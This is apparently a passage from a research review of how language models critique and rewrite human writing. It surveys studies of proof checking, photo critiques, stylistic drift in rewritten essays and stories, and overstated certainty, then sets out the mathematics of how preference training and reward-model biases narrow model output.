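Claude and Gemini accepted at least half of the bad proofs. GPT-5.5 caught more but also rejected many good ones, almost always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Models often reached the right verdict without giving an adequate reason. The resulting difference between the last two columns, 18 points for GPT-5.5, resembles Saunders and colleagues' discriminator-critique gap. Counting only verdicts would overestimate how many useful critiques the model could write.

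Models would probably do better on an ordinary selection of proofs, because the researchers chose ones on which a checking model gave inconsistent verdicts. Newer models may also do better, since those tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The pattern of errors is still informative. GPT-5.5 rarely made structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, but often missed them when checking. They accounted for only 2 of its 94 failed proofs, but for 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. On problems where the researchers could compare both abilities, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, but skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to overall skill at checking them.

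Kong and colleagues also trained a smaller model to check proofs. In a separate test, it rejected 67.3 per cent of invalid proofs when it had been rewarded only for the right verdict, and 72.1 per cent when it had also been rewarded for reasons that matched the experts'. This suggests that teaching a model to explain faults can help it detect them, though the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be partly chance.

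A model may also do poorly because of a poor prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than leading ones at checking competition proofs, though up to 25 per cent less consistent. With better prompts, a fairly small Qwen model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model already had some of the ability, as did the freshmen who revised better after eight minutes of instruction.

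Research papers are closer to ordinary prose. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors, including false claims and faulty reasoning, in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of the errors when it reviewed a paper in a single pass, and 71.6 per cent when it reviewed one passage at a time, alongside the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper so far. The gains were largest for errors in the prose. Local critique can therefore find faults that involve distant parts of a text, if the critic keeps track of the whole.

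Different models also found different errors, and six together found 83.3 per cent. When the researchers put the system online, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. We would expect this from the arithmetic for the basketball scores, since papers contain far more sound passages than faulty ones. Under this system, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on weaker papers and still averaged 16 on stronger ones.

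All these critics were meant to look for faults. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether models would object to a false assumption in a request for recommendations without being asked to check for one. Eleven models detected the false assumption only 52 per cent of the time on average, but when they did, they could usually locate the problem. Detection was the main obstacle here, whereas many of the proof checkers detected a fault and then explained it badly.

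### Critiques that follow a checklist

A critique can be accurate and still be nearly the same for every work. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each photograph had three critiques by other members. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 and eight open models that accept images to critique the same photographs, usually in 50 to 150 words.

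People were more selective than the models. They mentioned composition in 48 per cent of their critiques, lighting in 23 per cent and mood in about 11 per cent. All nine models mentioned composition in over 97 per cent of theirs, and lighting and mood in more than 60 per cent. The researchers counted keywords, which exaggerates the difference because people often make these points in plain language. A second count by a language model narrowed the gap, especially for mood, but didn't remove it. When limited to 30 to 60 words, about the length of a human critique, the models covered less but were still less selective than people.

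The models also repeated themselves. Three critiques of one photograph by the same model scored between 0.80 and 0.96 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. The human critiques scored 0.44, though the comparison is a little unfair because three different people wrote them. Models that saw only the photographer's title and description wrote critiques that resembled the human ones almost as much as when they saw the photograph. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the description and a habitual style of critique.

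Some of the smaller models praised flaws in photographs. One photographer had taken a picture to help a friend sell wood-burned art, and parts of the art were out of focus. People commented on the focus, but Qwen2-VL-7B called the blur "a pleasing bokeh effect", meaning an attractive soft background. Another photographer asked whether the blur in a night scene was a mistake, and two small models called it an effective artistic choice. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. In the same examples, GPT-5.5 and the larger open models identified the fault and suggested a sensible remedy, but they still wrote at length and covered most of the usual topics.

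Thoroughness isn't necessarily a defect. Four models acting as judges usually preferred the larger models' critiques to the human ones, and a photographer can ignore comments that don't help. But someone who followed every comment would change many things that weren't problems. Such a critic might comment on the tone, pacing and imagery of Teo's paragraph as well as the date, and acting on all of these comments would nearly rewrite it. Asking for three critiques at once made the models more selective and less repetitive, but each critique still covered about twice as many topics as a human one.

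## What changes when a model rewrites a whole text

When a critic comments too much, the writer can ignore most of the comments. A model that rewrites the whole text immediately applies its own suggestions, and the writer has to compare the two versions to find out what changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the changes went too far. To judge that, it helps to know what the writer would have done with the same draft and advice.

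### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues compared student and model revisions of essays written before ChatGPT was released. In 2021, 86 university students drafted newspaper opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, covering everything from word choice to evidence, and the students revised their essays. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

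Each model worked under five instructions: a general one to revise the essay, one to correct the grammar, one to expand on the ideas, one to complete the essay from its first paragraph, and one to make what the researchers call minimal edits. The name "minimal edits" is misleading, because the prompt read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

The researchers compared content using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and developers train that model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so the distance between a draft and its revision shows how far the revision moved the text. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region where none of the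 human essays lay.

To compare wording, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the word counts. Let P(w) be the share of the draft's words that are the word w, Q(w) the same share in the revision, and M(w) the average of the two. Summing over all words, the divergence is:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The score is 0 when both versions use the same words equally often, and 1 when they have no words in common. Correcting the date in Teo's paragraph gives a score of 1/78, or about 0.013, because one word in 78 differs. The invented full rewrite scores about 0.46. Scores for a paragraph aren't directly comparable with scores for an essay, because an essay repeats its common words more often.

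The students' revisions mostly had divergence scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, even though its revisions moved the least in the embedding comparison. GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly three times the students', and many of its essays scored above 0.7.

The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays. Under the general instruction, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent, while the students' revisions typically changed any such category by less than 5 per cent. Even under the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. They also used more positive and negative emotional language. One student had joked that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*. Gemini's expanded version dropped the reference to the film and kept only "futuristic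 fiction".

These figures measure how much the models changed the essays, but Abdulhai and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the revisions. The students may have revised too little, as Sommers's students did. It is harder to defend the models for moving the essays in the same direction, because the essays had different faults and drew different comments. Revisions that responded to these should have moved the essays in different directions, as the students' revisions did. More formality might suit a newspaper piece, but it would still make the essays more alike.

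### When people choose how to use a model

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without it. Twenty-seven of the 55 relied heavily on the model. The other 28 generated less than 40 per cent of their text with it, and mostly used it for information or advice, if at all.

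The light users wrote essays that resembled the control group's, and felt much the same about their work. The heavy users' essays formed a separate, tight cluster in the embedding comparison and were neutral on the question 68.9 per cent more often than the control group's. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

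This seems to favour asking a model for advice over asking it for text, but only access to the model was randomly assigned, and participants chose how to use it. People without strong views on money and happiness may have been more likely both to have the model write their essay and to end up with a neutral one. Light users also, by definition, wrote most of their essays themselves, so it isn't surprising that those essays looked human-written. A better test would randomly assign some people to receive only advice and others to receive full drafts.

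Abdulhai and colleagues also studied reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers with one human review and one that a detection tool classed as model-written. The model-written reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on reproducibility, while human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. A model that writes a whole review can therefore change which faults the review raises, as well as how they are worded.

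### Three hundred personal stories

For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen tested larger models on more personal writing. He used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as online forums and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three separate instructions: to rewrite it, to improve it while preserving its meaning, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

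When the models tried to improve the stories, they used on average 31 per cent fewer contractions, 9 per cent fewer first-person pronouns and 67 per cent more commas. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent. The models all shifted each of the 13 style markers in the same direction, but this is a little less impressive than it sounds because several of the markers overlap. For instance, five of them describe vocabulary.

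Van Nuenen measured the size of each change with Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a standard deviation. For most markers, a d of 1 means that rewriting moved the stories by about as much as they typically differ from the average. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. The mean d across markers and models was 1.11 when the models were told to improve the stories and 1.16 when they were told to rewrite them. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced it to 0.76.

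The instruction to preserve voice limited what the models added more than what they removed. It roughly halved the increases in emotion words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 per cent. It also made Claude's rewrites more alike. They differed from one another 9 per cent less than the originals did when Claude was told simply to improve the text, but 16 per cent less when it was told to preserve voice.

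Van Nuenen also tested whether the rewrites still resembled their sources in style. A program compared each rewrite with all 300 originals, using only features such as letter patterns and word length, and picked the closest. It picked the right original for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent expected from guessing. A reader could easily have matched most of them by plot. There is no figure for how often the program could match a writer's own revision to the original.

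The models also seemed to move the stories towards a common style. GPT-5.4 removed contractions from oral histories, which had many, but added a few to more formal written recollections. The experiment can't show why models from three companies shift style in the same direction, though preference training is one possible cause.

### Did the rewrites change the meaning?

Van Nuenen concluded that the rewrites mainly changed style, based on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each rewrite and its original. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. GPT-5.4's rewrites had the highest average, at 0.90. Claude's averaged 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of stories averaged only 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues used an embedding model from the same family and concluded that the models had changed the essays' meaning.

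The two sets of measurements disagree less than the conclusions drawn from them. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity s and distance d are related by s = 1 − d²/2, so a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of 0.55. Under the "minimal" instruction, Abdulhai and colleagues reported shifts of 0.23 to 0.35 on a two-dimensional map, which can shorten distances but not lengthen them. Even a shift of 0.35 is therefore consistent with a similarity as high as 0.94.

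The main difference is what the researchers compared the rewrites with. Almost any rewrite looks faithful compared with an unrelated story and drastic compared with a student's light revision. Neither comparison isolates meaning, because an embedding reflects topic, wording and style together. Part of the essays' shift could therefore be greater formality.

Embeddings can also miss a complete reversal of meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as an example. People rated a paraphrase of it 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, but eight of nine embedding models scored the headline as closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. Across many sentence pairs that people considered very similar, the negation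 scored closer than the paraphrase nearly a quarter of the time. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about funding scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Reversing one sentence in a whole essay would presumably affect the score even less than it does in these single-sentence comparisons.

In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, one of Claude's grammar edits reversed a student's claim. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude's version said that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded, without the "perhaps", that America wasn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. This kind of change may not show up in word counts at all, because swapping "perks" and "cons" in a sentence leaves the Jensen-Shannon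 divergence between the two versions' word distributions at 0.

Some of van Nuenen's own results also suggest that more than style changed. The rewrites had fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". A story loses content when the narrator's reasons for acting are removed. In one story, the narrator worried about a stranger online because they love to keep everyone around them happy. Claude, asked to preserve the voice, turned this into a "deep, almost instinctive need" and added "Something inside me shifted." Claude kept the events the same but gave the narrator feelings that the writer never mentioned.

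### Claims that become more certain

Researchers need to look at particular claims to show that rewriting changes meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in certainty by asking five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed how certain the claim sounded in 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 per cent of the medical ones. When they rewrote scientific findings as news reports, the figure reached 75 per cent.

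Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as to make it less certain. In one example, a radiologist gave lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a scan, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. The invented rewrite of Teo's paragraph does the same with the astronaut's watch. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Prompts designed to prevent these changes only reduced them.

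How certain a text sounds is partly a matter of opinion. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge it, after checking the model's judgements against those of 129 people. The model agreed with the consensus better than the average person did, but the people agreed only weakly with one another, so many individual judgements are open to doubt. The overall shift towards certainty is more convincing, since random disagreement should go equally in both directions. People also tend to add certainty, and Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens to about 30 per cent of scientific findings when the media report them.

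Changes like these are also harder to notice inside a rewrite. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". A model then reworded everything around the altered sentence but kept that sentence word for word. Four models judged whether each version preserved the original's meaning. No version did, and the table shows how often the judges wrongly approved them.

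| Judge | Planted change alone | Same change inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges' checklist included items such as qualifications, frequency and causal claims. Without it, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when that was the only change, but approved it inside a rewrite, even while describing it as a minor shift. Kaliutau checked 24 rewrites and found that 20 might have altered the meaning in other ways. The judges therefore often had more reason to reject the rewrites than the single changes, but they approved more of the rewrites.

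The experiment suggests that a rewrite can both introduce a false claim and make it harder to find. The result is also a reason to distrust any study that relies on a model's overall verdict to confirm that rewriting preserved the meaning. However, the experiment didn't measure how often models make such changes unprompted, and the judges were fairly small models.

### Traces of a first language

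Writing style can carry information about the writer, including their native language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) tested how well two classifiers could infer this background from the English abstracts of research papers. The eight possible groups were British English, American English and six other languages. The study scored the classifiers by F1, which combines how many members of each group they found with how often their guesses were right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.13.

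When GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models rewrote the abstracts, F1 fell by between 0.15 and 0.35, averaged over three prompts. Two of the prompts asked only for proofreading or for corrections to grammar, spelling and phrasing. Many scientists would be glad to lose some of these traces, especially mistakes, but the rewriting also made British English harder to recognise, and British English needs no correcting. For papers from 2015 or earlier, one classifier recognised 56 per cent of the British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11 per cent afterwards.

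Language models probably didn't start this trend. In the original abstracts, the two classifiers' scores fell from about 0.72 for papers up to 2015 to about 0.63 for 2016 to 2022, and then to about 0.61 for 2023 to 2025, a drop that was not statistically significant. Utami and Sasano suspect that better machine translation, which became widely available around 2016, caused much of the earlier decline. They call their rewriting result an upper bound, because real authors use models selectively. Part of the drop after rewriting might also come from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with rewritten text, since they had trained on papers from 2021 or earlier.

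### Making a model's draft sound like oneself

Perhaps people could let a model write and then edit the text back into their own style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 people and tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants did some of the tasks alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves.

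The editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style more than towards other people's, so the participants weren't just making the text sound generically human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut a description of someone's boundless generosity to "an amazing man". But the edited texts were still much closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing. They also resembled one another more than texts that people had written alone did.

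The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the edited texts and the ones they had written themselves as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study did notice a loss of voice, perhaps because they hadn't been trying to restore it.

The style measure may reflect features that writers don't care about. The comparison is also imperfect, because people edited drafts for one set of tasks and wrote alone for another. Still, the experiment shows that local edits preserve the surrounding text whether the editor or a model wrote it. A person who makes only local edits to a model's draft therefore ends up with mostly the model's writing.

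### Small models and broad requests

Abdulhai and colleagues used small, inexpensive models, and larger ones might preserve the original better. The best evidence against this is Van Nuenen's study, in which larger, newer models also moved the stories in a common direction. Size doesn't seem to explain much in Belem and colleagues' study either. The very small GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty of 30 per cent of sentences on average, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B changed 49 per cent. But the amount of drift can vary a great deal between models, and newer ones may drift less. Van Nuenen's average effect was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini.

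The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem. Van Nuenen asked for an improved or rewritten story in every prompt and never told the models to leave sound sentences alone. Abdulhai and colleagues explicitly asked for a rewrite in their "minimal" prompt. Someone who asks for a rewrite has little reason to object to new wording, though they might reasonably object to a changed conclusion.

Narrower requests led to much smaller changes. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for grammar corrections, the embeddings of GPT-5 mini's and Gemini's revisions shifted by only about 0.05 and 0.04, roughly a sixth as far as under the "minimal" prompt. Some of this shift may have come from the experts' comments, which covered content as well as grammar. In a comparison using a different embedding model, Gemini's and GPT-5 mini's shifts were about three times as large with the comments as without them.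 The paper's claim that grammar edits significantly alter meaning is therefore based mostly on examples such as the reversed argument about perks and cons. Those are real errors that embeddings are bad at detecting, but nobody has counted how common they are.

The prompt may be only part of the explanation. *Reviser* (2026) compared small models of the same size, trained on the same data either to edit a text or to rewrite it in full. The rewriting models more often changed wording they should have kept, though they were better at correcting grammar.

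## How whole-output ratings push models towards one style

Preference training could be why models from different companies changed van Nuenen's stories in the same direction. The mathematics of this training shows how a model can come to write almost always in a style that raters only mildly prefer. It is less clear how far this happens in practice, or whether it accounts for the changes in rewritten texts.

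### How a small majority becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare two versions of the paragraph about Teo that differ in one phrase. In version A he is "carefully studying each timepiece", and in version B he would "glare at some poor mantel clock". Preference training usually assumes that each version y has a reward, r(y), and that the chance of a rater choosing A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

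P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model trained on many such comparisons should learn roughly the same difference.

The next step is to adjust the language model. Let π(y) be the probability that the new model produces y, and π₀(y) the probability under the reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage. Training tries to maximise:

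average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets how heavily training penalises any difference.

To find the best solution, define π\*(y) as π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence can't be negative, the maximum comes when π is the same as π\*. In other words:

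π\*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

DPO has the same optimum.

If the reference model was equally likely to write either phrase, the new model's odds of writing A are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, A appears 60 per cent of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A appears about 98 per cent of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Model writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
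|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers an output to its only rival, the trained model's probability of producing it is proportional to π₀(y) × p^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the ratio for the two phrases is 0.6¹⁰ to 0.4¹⁰, which is again 58 to 1. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the last column of the table shows the weakest effect in that range.

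The same pressure can make A the most common output even if the reference model rarely wrote it. If the reference model wrote A 10 per cent of the time, a 60 per cent majority for A with β = 0.1 would raise that to about 87 per cent. Real training stops short of the optimum, and reward models are imperfect, so these percentages show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Why this suits dates better than voices

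Exaggerating a majority is useful when the minority is wrong. If 60 per cent of raters choose the paragraph with the correct date, the developer wants the model to give the correct date nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree 37 per cent of the time in the dataset they used, probably often through random error, and that favouring the majority cancels out such errors, as a vote would. But the 40 per cent who preferred the glare didn't make an error, and the formula can't distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake.

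A text also contains many matters of taste. Suppose a paragraph involves twenty independent choices of phrasing, each with a 60 per cent majority, and that their rewards add up. A model that chose each phrasing as often as raters prefer it would side with the majority on all twenty about once in 27,000 paragraphs. With β = 0.1, it would do so in 71 per cent of them. The average rater would disagree with eight of the twenty choices, so the resulting style might not be any rater's favourite.

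Slocum and colleagues tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After DPO, the model's two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative kept reusing the same name, Dr. Amelia in their examples, and the same family relationship. They then split the penalty into two parts to encourage variety without letting the model move further from the reference model. The stories became more varied, with fewer garbled words than they got by making the DPO model's sampling more random. This supports their view that the penalty contributes to the problem. But the Mistral model had already been through instruction training, so DPO may not have caused all of the repetition.

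### A preference for familiar text

It is still unclear which phrase the majority will prefer. If raters favoured the glare, training would make models more vivid. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters lean towards familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like things they have met before and tend to trust text that is easy to process.

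They use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is, and split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here u(y) is the text's real usefulness, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this into the earlier formula turns the second part into π₀(y)^(α/β), so the optimum becomes:

π\*(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, which makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. With an exponent of 3, for example, a phrase that the reference model used 60 per cent of the time, with an equally useful alternative the other 40 per cent, would appear 77 per cent of the time. Typicality matters most when several outputs are about equally useful, as with many choices of wording, because u(y) is then nearly the same for each.

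To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one was about 17 to 19 percentage points more likely than the other to be rated more helpful.

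Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A clumsy or incomplete answer could be both less probable and less helpful, and raters would be right to mark it down. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole text. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent α is 200 times smaller. With β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.03, rather than the 6.7 given by using 0.57 directly. With β = 0.01, it would be about 1.29. The evidence is therefore much better for the direction of the bias than for its strength.

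A second test used four preference datasets, including one with labels from GPT-4. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs. In the calculation, even this modest lean is enough to push a model towards one style if β is small.

As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* also proposes asking a model for several responses along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time, so the variety evidently survives training in some form. But the increase is only weak evidence that typicality bias suppressed that variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model to list all the answers it could, without mentioning probabilities, worked about as well or better. The increase may come from asking for a list, since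 the items in a list normally differ.

### What reward models add

Raters' preferences reach the language model only through the reward model, which can learn those preferences incorrectly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five surface traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinion, and vagueness. For each trait, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, and a second rewrite then removed what had been added. Comparing two rewrites made the side effects of rewriting less likely to distort the result. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

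The four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable. If each judge had a 70 per cent chance of matching the wider population's preference, a majority of three would still be wrong 22 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward model would appear to fail that often. But random error among the judges can't explain a rate above 50 per cent.

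Reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5 per cent of the time. People liked the lists too, so the models' rankings differed from theirs only about 15 per cent of the time. A drift towards lists would therefore reflect what raters wanted, at least when they judged one answer at a time, while a drift towards jargon would be closer to an error in the reward model.

The error may start in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Those answers may also have been more expert. But if a reward model learned to reward the jargon itself, the formula with β = 0.1 would turn that 54.4 per cent into about 85 per cent. On the rewritten pairs, the five traits correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

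Using a general-purpose model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people were evenly split. Bharadwaj and colleagues improved the reward models by training them on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the exaggerated trait was worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5 per cent, but most of it remained.

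### Which stage of training narrows the output?

Preference training is only one stage of post-training. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems. If outputs already become more alike during supervised fine-tuning, preference training can't fully explain the similarity.

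Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
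|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost diversity at different stages. Think had little diversity left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data. Think's examples came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

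Not all of this loss of variety is harmful. On tasks with checkable answers, some of it came from the models making fewer mistakes. A judging model preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, whereas RL-Zero kept its variety and won only about half its comparisons. The judging model might also favour typical prose, however. After training, the stories used a wider vocabulary but became more alike in meaning, so greater variety in wording can hide a loss of variety in content.

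Other studies place the loss of diversity at different stages of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell at every stage in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In Zhang and colleagues' test of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, it fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model to 5.3 per cent after DPO. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found strong convergence straight after supervised fine-tuning, and found that base models also converge on the same outputs under certain prompts. On this account, later training reveals and amplifies an existing tendency. That fits the formula, in which the reference model's probabilities multiply everything else. Preference training can make a rare output common, but it can't easily do so for an output that the reference model would almost never produce.

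In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably narrow a model's output. They compared how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers do. On three social surveys, three of the four models began with typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and became less so. However, this was supervised fine-tuning on human data. Skobelev and colleagues note that the distortions built into preference training persist however much preference data a developer collects.

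Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. During training, a model samples its more likely outputs more often, so those outputs receive more reinforcement. If two outputs are equally good and a third is worse, the more likely of the two good ones increases its lead. They say this happens even with equal rewards, but by their own equation nothing changes if every output earns the same reward. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also works against the effect, so their argument applies best to reinforcement learning without one. Olmo 3's final training stage had no such penalty, yet it slightly increased the diversity of the Think model's outputs and slightly reduced that of the Instruct model's, so the collapse isn't as inevitable as the theory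 suggests.

### The missing comparison

Even a complete account of lost diversity wouldn't explain drift in rewriting. Most of these studies measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from one another, while drift is the distance between a writer's draft and the model's version of it. A model that always corrected only the date in Teo's paragraph would show no diversity, but it would leave the rest of the paragraph unchanged. If it instead retold the paragraph in a different borrowed style each time, its versions would be diverse and Teo's voice would still be lost.

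*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined convergence across different texts, which is closer to what van Nuenen and Abdulhai and colleagues observed. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued the openings of human stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a self-publishing website. The differences in style between these three sources were more than 90 per cent smaller in the fully trained model's continuations than in the human ones. The continuations also moved between topics in more even steps. The variation in these steps was 8 per cent below the human level in the base model, 15 per cent below after supervised fine-tuning and 22 per cent below at the end of training. The change from 8 to 15 per cent may partly reflect the prompt, because the base model received only the story, while later versions also received an instruction in chat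 format.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models under more closely matched conditions. They had both continue the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5 per cent of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. Detectors have probably learned mainly from the output of tuned models, which would exaggerate the gap. But a simpler measure gave a similar result. In all five kinds of writing tested, the tuned models' text shared fewer long word sequences with older human writing than the base models' text did.

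Anand and colleagues then averaged the internal values that each model computes while generating text, and subtracted the base model's average from the tuned model's. When they removed this difference from the tuned model as it wrote, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in 8 of the 11 models. Much of the recognisable style therefore seems to be a distinct product of post-training. The experiment can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

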